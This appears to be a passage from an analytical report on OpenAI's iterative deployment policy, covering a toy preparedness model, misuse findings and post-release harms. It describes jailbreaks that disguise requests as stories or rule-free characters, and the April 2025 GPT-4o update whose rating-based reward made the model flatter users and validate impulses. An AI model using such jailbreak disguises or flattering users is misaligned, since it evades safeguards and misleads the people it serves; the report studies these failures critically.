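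In its March 2022 post on the lessons of GPT-3, OpenAI wrote that it tried to learn as much as possible at small scale and apply those findings before larger launches, which is a modest version of premise 3. It called first-hand experience of the latest systems "invaluable" for understanding them. It also repeated a concern from its 2018 charter that AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. In a June 2022 joint statement with Cohere and AI21 Labs, OpenAI accepted that in some cases no amount of prevention can rule out unintended harm.

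But these earlier texts do not amount to a case for giving the whole public free access at once. OpenAI based the March 2022 post on its experience deploying models through an API, and listed starting with a small group of users among its strategies. It also noted that its approach might not suit every AI system, and that some models would benefit more than others from study before deployment. The post does not mention takeoff or a compute overhang, and its mention of a race is not an argument that release would make the world safer on balance.

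### The 2025 restatement

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI based the policy on the view that AI progress is continuous. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the earlier view, developers could practice for that moment only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI argued that if progress is continuous, they can instead learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

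OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test". It said that people who expected AI to advance in a sudden jump saw the release as harmful to safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

Continuity supports premises 3 and 4, because lessons are more likely to carry over when the steps are small, and people have more time to adjust. It supports premise 6 much less. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argued that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of interest in AI and spending on it, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. None of these effects depends much on whether progress is continuous. Someone who expects steady progress can still object that ChatGPT made everyone hurry, so the "Rorschach test" leaves out a large part of the disagreement.

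A safeguard can also fail suddenly even when systems become steadily more useful. Mowshowitz, who supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, thought that some new models had already been abrupt changes and that later ones might make earlier precautions useless. He would accept the policy only if developers also used it to work out when to stop. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised a similar concern when he spoke to Nolan for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). He said that the approach works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes, and he was not convinced that the differences between OpenAI's systems were that small. Altman had acknowledged the difficulty a year earlier in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), where he said that a major update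 every couple of years would have to give way to smaller and more frequent steps, and that it was not obvious how to do this.

OpenAI has not claimed that progress will stay gradual. In 2023 Altman expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it started slowly. In November 2025 OpenAI described two schools of thought. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies and society has a chance to adapt. In the other, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) develops at a speed humanity has not seen before, and society may struggle to adapt in the "normal way". OpenAI thought that AI about as capable as the systems of that time should spread widely with little extra regulation, but that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. The continuity premise is therefore weaker for the systems that iterative deployment is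 supposed to prepare people for than for those OpenAI had already released.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the 2025 post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. Brundage, who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release and is listed first on the March 2022 post about lessons from deployment, did not oppose iterative deployment. Nolan reported that he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with the later policy and said it foreshadowed that policy, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of this rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

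The documents favour Brundage's account. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI began the history of its model deployment with GPT-2. It said it had been cautious because it was uncertain about malicious uses such as phishing, and that finding no significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full model. It did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. GPT-2 was a staged release of one family of models, whereas iterative deployment covers a succession of systems, but the method was much the same. OpenAI released something limited, looked for harm, and used the result to decide what to do next.

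How OpenAI describes the GPT-2 release affects who bears the burden of proof. If the release was an early case of iterative deployment, the policy includes holding a model back while looking for evidence of harm. If it was a mistake based on an outdated theory, holding back is what the policy replaced. Brundage feared that OpenAI was moving towards the second position, in which the company keeps releasing models unless people who want caution have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". GPT-2 did little harm, but that does not settle whether holding it back was a mistake, since OpenAI did not know in February 2019 that the harm would be small and found out partly by releasing the model slowly.

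OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, but it seems to have edited the passage at some point. The version Mowshowitz quoted reads "didn't release the model", while the current page reads "initially didn't release the model". The closest thing to a reply came in April 2026 from Altman (2026), in *Our principles*. He called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but wrote that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Altman thus accepts Brundage's point that the policy grew out of the GPT-2 release, but rejects the concern that motivated it. He also explained the concern as uncertainty about the effects on society, which is closer to Brundage's account than to the 2025 post.

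### How OpenAI staff defended the policy in 2026

OpenAI staff were still defending the policy in January 2026, when Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy, explained the reasoning on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026) and took questions about whether the policy had always worked as intended.

Altman's defence in April rested mostly on premise 4. He wrote that society has to contend with, understand and integrate each level of AI capability before moving on, and that this takes time. The ChatGPT launch post had a different emphasis and was entirely about learning from users. Altman also wrote that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when developers and governments would have to solve serious problems together before going further. He expected the behaviour of AI systems to become increasingly hard to predict. This supports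 premise 1, because tests would then miss more, but counts against premise 3, because experience with one system would be a poorer guide to the next.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a different kind of reason in September (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI, for example to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. He said this would be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment efforts, but warned that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A developer could act on his argument by supplying defensive systems to selected organisations, since it does not depend on learning from the public or giving society time. The argument does assume that other developers will build dangerous AI, and if premise 6 is false, OpenAI's own releases have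 helped to bring that danger closer.

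## A simple model of when early release leaves society better prepared

Premises 4 and 6 can have opposite implications for how prepared society is. A public release gives people something to adapt to, but if it also speeds up AI development, they have less time to adapt before stronger systems arrive. A small model, made for this report as an illustration, can help show when the first effect outweighs the second. Its numbers are invented, so it cannot show whether releasing ChatGPT was a good idea, only what the answer depends on.

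### How the model works

Let c be the capability of the best AI systems, measured in arbitrary points. It starts at zero and grows by r points a year. Let p be society's preparedness on the same scale, so that p = 30 means that people and institutions can cope with systems of capability 30. The gap, c − p, is the capability that society is not ready for. When AI systems are public, society closes the gap at a rate proportional to its size:

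dp/dt = k(c − p)

Here k is the speed of adaptation. With k = 0.5, preparedness grows at a yearly rate equal to half the current gap. If capability stood still, the gap would shrink by about 39% in the first year rather than 50%, because adaptation slows as the gap narrows. When developers keep their systems secret, nobody outside can see the gap, so preparedness stays at zero.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, works out possible responses, carries them out and measures whether they help. To defend against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company might make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or plant false documents on its servers so that thieves gain less. The parameter k represents how quickly society completes this cycle.

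A single number for preparedness cannot represent a country that is ready for phishing but not for mass job losses. Preparedness would also be hard to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) treats the capacities behind a society's resilience as something researchers cannot observe directly.

To find the gap, call it g. Growing capability adds r points to it each year and adaptation removes kg, so dg/dt = r − kg. Starting from zero, this gives g = (r/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) after t years. Capability reaches level c after c/r years, so the gap at that level is:

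g = (r/k)(1 − e^(−kc/r))

If progress continues for long enough, the gap settles near r/k, where society adapts as fast as AI improves.

Economists have used equations of this form for decades. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) uses one to describe how the technology that businesses use catches up with the best available, at a speed that depends on education. The best available technology improves exponentially in that paper, so the gap settles at a constant percentage rather than a constant number of points. As in the model here, the size of the gap depends on the pace of progress divided by the speed of catching up. Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple", and the model here is simpler than theirs.

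### Four cases

The table compares four cases at the moment when capability reaches 50.

| Case | r | k | Years to reach 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 10 | No adaptation | 5 | 50 |
| Visible release at the old pace | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 18.4 |
| Release that speeds up progress | 15 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 24.3 |
| Release that speeds up progress and adaptation alike | 15 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 18.4 |

Release leaves a smaller gap than secrecy in all three visible cases, and would do so at any pace of progress, because society does some adapting on the way to 50 instead of none. A developer that worked in secret until it reached 50 and then published everything would have to stop improving its systems for about two years before the gap fell to 18.4.

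This result depends on comparing the cases at the same capability. Release has less of an advantage when they are compared on the same date. After five years, capability under secrecy is 50 and the gap is 50, while under release with r = 15 and k = 0.5, capability is 75 and the gap is 27.5. If release had multiplied the pace by more than about 2.7, the gap after five years would be larger than under secrecy. Comparing at the same capability makes more sense if the danger comes mainly from what AI can do, but it ignores anything useful that happens in the extra years secrecy takes to reach that capability.

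### The break-even condition

At a given capability, the gap depends on r and k only through r/k, and it rises as r/k rises. A release that speeds up progress therefore leaves society worse prepared than a quieter visible release unless it speeds up adaptation by at least the same factor. In the table, the pace rises by a factor of 1.5, so k has to rise from 0.5 to 0.75 to keep the gap the same. If k rises by only a fifth, to 0.6, the gap is 21.6.

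The condition does not depend on the exact form of the equation. Nelson and Phelps also considered a model in which practice trails the frontier by a fixed lag. Suppose society is always ready for the AI of two years earlier. The gap is then 20 points when r = 10 and 30 points when r = 15. To bring the gap back to 20 points, the lag has to fall from 24 months to 16, so adaptation again has to become 1.5 times as fast.

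Only adaptation that the release causes counts towards break-even. If a government would have trained its officials in AI anyway, that training raises k in the quieter case too. With k = 0.75, a visible release at the old pace leaves a gap of 13.0, while the faster release leaves 18.4.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* says it is important for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. This sounds similar to the break-even condition, but if growth in preparedness stands for safety progress, the ratio can rise while the gap grows. It rises in every visible case in the model, including the one that ends with a gap of 24.3, because adaptation picks up as the gap widens. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* comes closer to the break-even condition. It aims for the world to be able to slow frontier development when needed so that societal resilience, safety and alignment "can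 keep pace".

### Secrecy or a quieter release

Altman has defended ChatGPT mainly by comparing its release with secrecy. In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a profile in The Atlantic's September 2023 issue, he said OpenAI could have kept working in private for another five years and ended up with "something jaw-dropping". He found it "deeply unpleasant to imagine" the public facing the result unprepared. He made the same comparison in a 2023 press interview, reposted in Picciano's *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview*, saying it was safer to share the technology gradually than to develop it "entirely behind closed doors" and then release it in full. In the model, the gap is 50 under secrecy and 24.3 under gradual release, which clearly supports Altman's position in this comparison.

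But OpenAI had already been releasing its models before ChatGPT. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman says the public reaction to ChatGPT confused him because GPT-3 had been out for almost three years and available through an API for about two and a half. OpenAI could have continued improving the models in its API, publishing test results and briefing governments without offering everyone a free chat page. If that had kept the old pace and the same speed of adaptation, the gap at 50 would have been 18.4, and releasing ChatGPT would have left society less prepared than this alternative.

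A defender can reply that a quieter release would have produced much less adaptation, since few teachers or legislators would have tried an API, and this may well be right. If quiet release gives k = 0.25, the gap at 50 is 28.5, compared with 24.3 for the faster release. In that case the public launch passes the break-even test, because it doubles the speed of adaptation while raising the pace by only half.

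The result therefore depends on how much adaptation needs public access. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between knowing that AI will soon have a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare, for example by helping power grid operators improve their security. The buffer can start with a clear forecast or with tests on a model that the public cannot use, and Toner favours lengthening it by improving forecasts and delaying wide access somewhat. On the numbers in the table, preparing without public access would match the faster release if it produced two thirds as much adaptation as public use does and kept the old pace.

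Forecasts and tests seem more likely to meet that standard for specialised dangers such as cyberattacks, where a fairly small number of experts can do much of the preparation, than for cheating in schools, where millions of people have to change what they do. Toner also warns that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short.

It is also unclear how long a quieter release would have kept the pace slower. Google and Meta were building similar technology, and one of them might have launched a popular chatbot if OpenAI had not. If a rival had done so a year later, with the same effect on the pace, progress would have run at 10 points a year for one year and 15 after that. The gap at 50 would then be 24.2, almost the same as the 24.3 from releasing at once. If the rival had waited three years, the gap would be 22.6. So even if ChatGPT did speed up AI, OpenAI's choice made little difference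 to preparedness in this model unless the slower pace would have lasted for several years. Anthropic held back its own chatbot in 2022, which shows that a developer could wait, but other developers might not have done the same.

The table's factor of 1.5 is only an example. How much release changed the pace is an empirical question, and the evidence on investment and new developers bears on it.

### What the model leaves out

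The model counts time as useful only for adapting to systems people can see, so it leaves out safety research that takes time whether or not anything is released. An experiment may take a year to run, and a side effect may take longer to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting. The paper assumes that scaling up cannot be reversed, so learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. It proves that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed outcome for a regulator who does not know what a company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. The limit caps how far the company may have scaled the technology up by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in.

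A slower pace has an advantage if research improves preparedness every year, whatever OpenAI releases. If research adds 2 points a year, secrecy leaves a gap of 40 and the quieter release a gap of 14.7. The release that speeds up both progress and adaptation leaves a gap of 15.9, and k would have to be about 0.83, instead of 0.75, for it to break even with the quieter release. The extra years are worth less, however, if researchers have only weak systems to study. OpenAI has said that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. That is a reason to build such models and give researchers access to them, but not necessarily to release them to the public. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of one model revealed failures that existing tests had missed.

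Irreversible harm also favours going slowly, because the gap along the way then matters as well as the gap at the end. If any gap above 20 risked permanent damage, the visible release at the old pace would approach that limit without crossing it, while the release with r = 15 and k = 0.5 would cross it after 2.2 years, at capability 33. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of labour disruption, which could cause so much dissatisfaction and instability that it became harder to address than at the start. Another reason for restraint, from Koh and Sanguanmoo, is that a society that has not yet scaled up a technology can still decide against it when bad news arrives.

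If the harm could be human extinction, even a small gap might be too large. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should not build it until they know how to avoid that. This objection applies to secret development as much as to public release. It favours quiet release only while the systems are too weak to cause such harm.

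A sudden jump in capability brings the gap in every visible case closer to the gap under secrecy. Suppose that AI capability reaches 20 at a steady pace and then jumps to 50. The gap is 42.6 after a visible release at the old pace and 44.6 after a release that speeds up progress alone, compared with 50 under secrecy. Early release still helps, but much less, and the pace of progress before the jump hardly matters. The main complication is that release could affect how likely a jump is. If holding back would build up a compute overhang, that favours early release, but release might also make a breakthrough more likely by starting a race that brings in more researchers and money.

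Preparedness can also decay, because a rule written for chatbots that answer questions may not fit systems that act on their own. If each new point of capability makes 1% of existing preparedness obsolete, the gap at capability 50 rises from 18.4 to 21.5 in the quieter case and from 24.3 to 27.3 in the faster one. The gap also keeps growing as AI improves, instead of settling at a fixed level. The break-even condition stays the same, but early release loses some of its advantage over secrecy, because part of what society learns from weak systems is out of date by the time strong ones arrive.

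Decay does the most damage when adaptation is already slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to adopt measures to reduce smoking after people widely understood the harm. If adaptation to AI were that slow, say k = 0.05, a visible release at the old pace would leave a gap of 44 at capability 50 even without decay, which is not much better than secrecy.

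## What OpenAI learned about how people use and misuse ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI learned about real use mainly from developers who built software on its API. After the release, it could observe the public directly. By June 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day, which gave OpenAI an unusually good opportunity to learn anything that real use reveals and tests miss. Nobody can read that many messages, so what the company learns depends on how it selects and sorts them.

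### From a conversation to a change in the model

To learn how people use and misuse ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with conversations, users' ratings of answers, and reports of problems. Some of the most useful information never reaches it. A student who believes a false answer has no reason to report it, and the victim of a scam written with ChatGPT may never have used ChatGPT. Users can also delete conversations or refuse to let OpenAI train on them. Because ratings measure whether an answer pleased someone, training on them can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth.

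The GPT-4 system card describes how OpenAI sorts this material. Automated classifiers search for text that may break its rules, while human reviewers check the classifiers' work and look at how people are using the system. OpenAI can then warn, suspend or ban a user. The volume of messages limits what reviewers can do. At the 2025 volume, a classifier that wrongly flagged one message in a thousand would produce 2.6 million false alarms a day. Making it less sensitive would reduce that number but let more real misuse through. Classifiers are also best at finding kinds of misuse their developers already know about, whereas much of OpenAI's claim to learn from deployment is about discovering new ones.

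OpenAI sometimes discovers misuse by chance. It found one job scam when the scammers happened to text one of its own investigators, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT scams range from silly money-making ploys to calculated political meddling*. The scammers had been using ChatGPT to write their recruitment messages.

Accounts closed by mistake are just as hard to count. In November 2026 users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning, and one said that it had rejected two appeals within minutes, according to the Russian-language article *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026). Nobody has verified these complaints, and OpenAI had not disclosed how many people were affected. If they are accurate, OpenAI is losing both customers and information, because appeals are one of the main ways to find out that a classifier is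 wrong.

Once OpenAI has confirmed a problem, it can change a rule, adjust a filter or add examples to the training data for a later model. Reviewers' judgements are usually reduced to labels or rankings before training, which record that one answer was worse than another but not why. Banning a user stops their misuse on ChatGPT, but OpenAI can then no longer see what they do, and they may continue with another company's model. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the company's investigators increasingly encountered operators who seemed to be using several models.

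### Jailbreaks and the training of GPT-4

Soon after the launch, users began to exchange prompts, known as jailbreaks, that got ChatGPT to ignore its safeguards. Many disguised a request, for instance as part of a story or as lines for a character who had no rules. They showed that training had taught the model to refuse requests that looked harmful but not to recognise the same requests in another form.

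When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described an addition to RLHF meant to make refusals more reliable. A classifier based on GPT-4 took a request, the model's answer and a set of written criteria as input, and labeled the answer as, for example, a clear refusal, an evasive refusal or a reply with forbidden content. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

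OpenAI reported in *Our approach to AI safety* that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. The figure comes from OpenAI's own testing and covers such requests in general, so it does not measure how many jailbreaks still worked. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that some did.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from ChatGPT's users. GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022, and more than 50 outside experts tested it for dangerous behaviour before its release in March 2023. ChatGPT was public for only about half of those seven months. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it credited both its testing programme and the lessons of ChatGPT, without separating their effects.

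User feedback played a clearer role in OpenAI's work on false statements. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them, along with further human comparisons, to train GPT-4 to make fewer false claims about the world. To reduce a different error, in which a model adds things that are not in a text it is supposed to rely on, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate the training examples. On internal tests, GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding the first kind of error and 29 points better at avoiding the second. The larger gain came from the method that did not rely on user feedback, but the two problems may differ in difficulty, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods.

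Paid testers could probably have found the simpler jailbreaks, since asking a model to play a character takes no special skill. OpenAI itself assumed that rewards would encourage people to look for problems when it ran a feedback contest with API credits as prizes. The public release added a large community whose members copied and improved one another's tricks for months, which would be hard to reproduce with a hired team. The disadvantage was that every successful trick worked on a product that anyone could use.

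### What people use ChatGPT for

The fullest account of ordinary use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September 2025, almost three years after the launch. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and classified one message from each. Six of its seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI, three of them also with Duke or Harvard. The seventh, the economist David Deming, was at Harvard.

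Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context. To check the method, the team compared the model's choices with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share for research. The team also studied the occupations and education of about 130,000 users through an outside vendor, whose system returned results only for groups of at least 100 people.

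| Share of all messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 53% | 73% |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | About 29% | About 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | About 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | Just over 7% |

Use for work also grew, from 213 million to 716 million messages a day, but other use grew eightfold. Chatterji and colleagues noted that most economic analysis of AI had instead concentrated on productivity in paid work, and OpenAI itself had spent part of 2022 trying to build expert chatbots for particular professions. In about two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied rather than produce new text.

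Programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, whereas an earlier study by Anthropic had found that 33% of work-related conversations with its Claude chatbot were about coding. These are shares of different totals, but even among ChatGPT's work messages, technical help of every kind made up only about 10%. Some programmers had probably moved to the API and to specialised coding tools, which the sample left out.

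The other surprise was that relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. An earlier estimate, based on posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora, had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. People who write online about their chatbot are unlikely to be typical users, so the newer figure is more credible. But at the June 2025 volume, 1.9% is still about 50 million messages a day, and the figure doesn't measure how vulnerable the senders were.

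In the first few months, about 80% of active users with a recognisably male or female first name had a male one, but by June 2025 only 48% did. A trial limited to the kind of person who signed up early would have missed many later users. This favours wide release, but only to a degree. The shift away from work happened mainly because existing users changed their habits, and the trend among people who had joined by mid-2024 was very close to the trend among all users. A developer could have seen much of the same shift by following a fixed group of volunteers, provided the group was varied enough and the trial lasted long enough. A random sample of 10,000 messages would be enough to estimate a share of 73% to within about one percentage point.

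A second study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Work accounted for 20.8% of them and coursework for 19.6%. The work share among the Indian users was 18.5%, below the 27% that Chatterji and colleagues had reported worldwide, probably in part because the sample was younger and included more students.

Most of these findings are about a product and its customers, and only some concern safety. Developers can use them to see where ordinary errors will do the most damage. About one message in ten is a request for tutoring or teaching, for example, so false answers there reach a great many learners. The findings show almost nothing about deliberate misuse, because the team excluded banned accounts and deleted conversations. The team also excluded users who gave their age as under 18 and everyone who was not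 logged in.

### Propaganda, scams and hacking

OpenAI began publishing reports on malicious use in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or groups of accounts that were breaking its rules together. It usually doesn't give the number of accounts. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was taking action every week against thousands or tens of thousands of accounts involved in a different kind of abuse, campaigns to copy its models.

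OpenAI had worried about influence operations since GPT-2, but for more than two years it found that they achieved little with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported "no significant audience increase due to our services". Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI let operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, getting people to see the result.

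Later cases were mostly similar. Two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI stopped in June 2026 gained little or no genuine engagement, according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection*. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a fake Israeli think tank. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reported that OpenAI placed the campaign near the bottom of the third level of a six-level impact scale.

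OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that some posts generated by ChatGPT received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them probably mattered more than the use of AI. In 2019 it had feared that cheap, convincing text would itself make propaganda more effective. Paid testers could not have corrected that fear, because they can find out whether a model will write propaganda but not whether anyone will read it. Outside researchers who study social media could have partly corrected it, since they can see how far fake accounts reach, though they usually can't tell which posts came from which model.

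A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 had more effect. Its operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation at the fifth level of the scale, the first time it had rated one that high. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work, so the case is poor evidence that ChatGPT made the deception succeed.

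An Iranian operation in the same report relied on ChatGPT more directly, using it to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. Real news outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The dates suggest the operation ran for more than a year before OpenAI stopped it.

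The operators also used ChatGPT for their paperwork, which gave OpenAI an unexpected source of information. In 2025 one Chinese group had it write a performance review that described how the group set up and ran its operation, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI described another case in February 2026, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

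Testers could not have provided this kind of evidence, and approved API customers would have been unlikely to. It is probably the best support for open access in the threat reports. However, much of it concerns hostile organisations more than the safety of the model, and OpenAI obtained it by running a service that those organisations also found useful. The Japanese case suggests that they did not need the service, but also that a refusal did little to protect the target.

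Scams seem to have caused more direct harm. In the February report, OpenAI described a network, probably in Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men with advertisements for a fake dating service and then pressed them for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggested income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. Another group posed as American law firms that recovered money for fraud victims, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate its messages. The FBI had issued a public warning about that scam, which provides some outside confirmation.

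The dating scam also involved an API customer, whose automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist. At least part of this lesson concerns the advance review of API applications, which OpenAI had stopped in November 2022. A reviewer might have asked who would talk to this chatbot and why, although the scammers could have lied.

OpenAI's findings on hacking were similar to those on propaganda. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that malicious users were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. Its examples included a hacking operation that tried to use AI to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. The report is useful evidence of what attackers did with the models of that time, but it does not establish how much damage the AI's help caused, and attackers may behave differently with more capable models.

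### What only OpenAI can check

Outsiders can verify some visible traces of an operation, such as a website, a news article or a social media post, but not how many similar operations OpenAI missed, how many accounts it banned by mistake, or whether the cases it published are typical. Dark Reading asked the company how exactly it disrupts malicious users, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

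The choice of cases matters because OpenAI sometimes has an interest in the subject. One of the Chinese campaigns it exposed in June 2026 spread the complaint that AI data centres raise household electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* called the campaign an attempt to manipulate "a legitimate debate". The campaign may well have been what OpenAI described, but OpenAI is a party to that debate and decides which operations to disclose.

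The malicious users' own accounts are not reliable either. In the Russian case, operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely claim credit for. OpenAI reported this itself, and its warnings about unverified claims make its reports more trustworthy. But readers still depend on OpenAI to notice such exaggerations.

The usage study is easier to check, though only in part. Chatterji and colleagues released classifications of 100,000 WildChat messages, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined similar questions using the Australian conversations in that collection. Others can use the released classifications to test the sorting method, but not to confirm the shares for ChatGPT itself, because WildChat's users were talking to a different chatbot, built on OpenAI's models, and knew that researchers would see what they wrote. The same difficulty arises at other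 companies, as with *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which Microsoft Research's own ethics board approved and which also depends on data that the public cannot obtain.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's conversations, but it does not rule out independent checks. In the usage study, no one read users' messages, and the study's vendor let the team query data about groups without seeing individual records. OpenAI could let outside researchers use similar methods to estimate how often each kind of misuse occurs and how often its classifiers miss it, in a sample that includes banned accounts.

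## Harms found after release: sycophancy and emotional reliance

ChatGPT can harm its own users in ordinary conversations, as well as helping scammers and propagandists harm other people. A sycophantic answer can reinforce a false belief or a dangerous plan, and some users come to rely on the chatbot emotionally at the expense of other relationships. These harms are the hardest cases for OpenAI's claim that it learns from deployment, because it was learning from the same people who were harmed.

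### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it finished the next day. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. But the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two post-mortems.

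The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers. The company had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

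An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

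Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Results from its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide.

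OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, noting that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. But the A/B test was weak evidence about whether the model was sycophantic. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings and then used good ratings as evidence that the training had worked, so if users tend to reward flattery, both steps contain the same error.

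By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, but did not say how many had used the faulty version or whether any were harmed.

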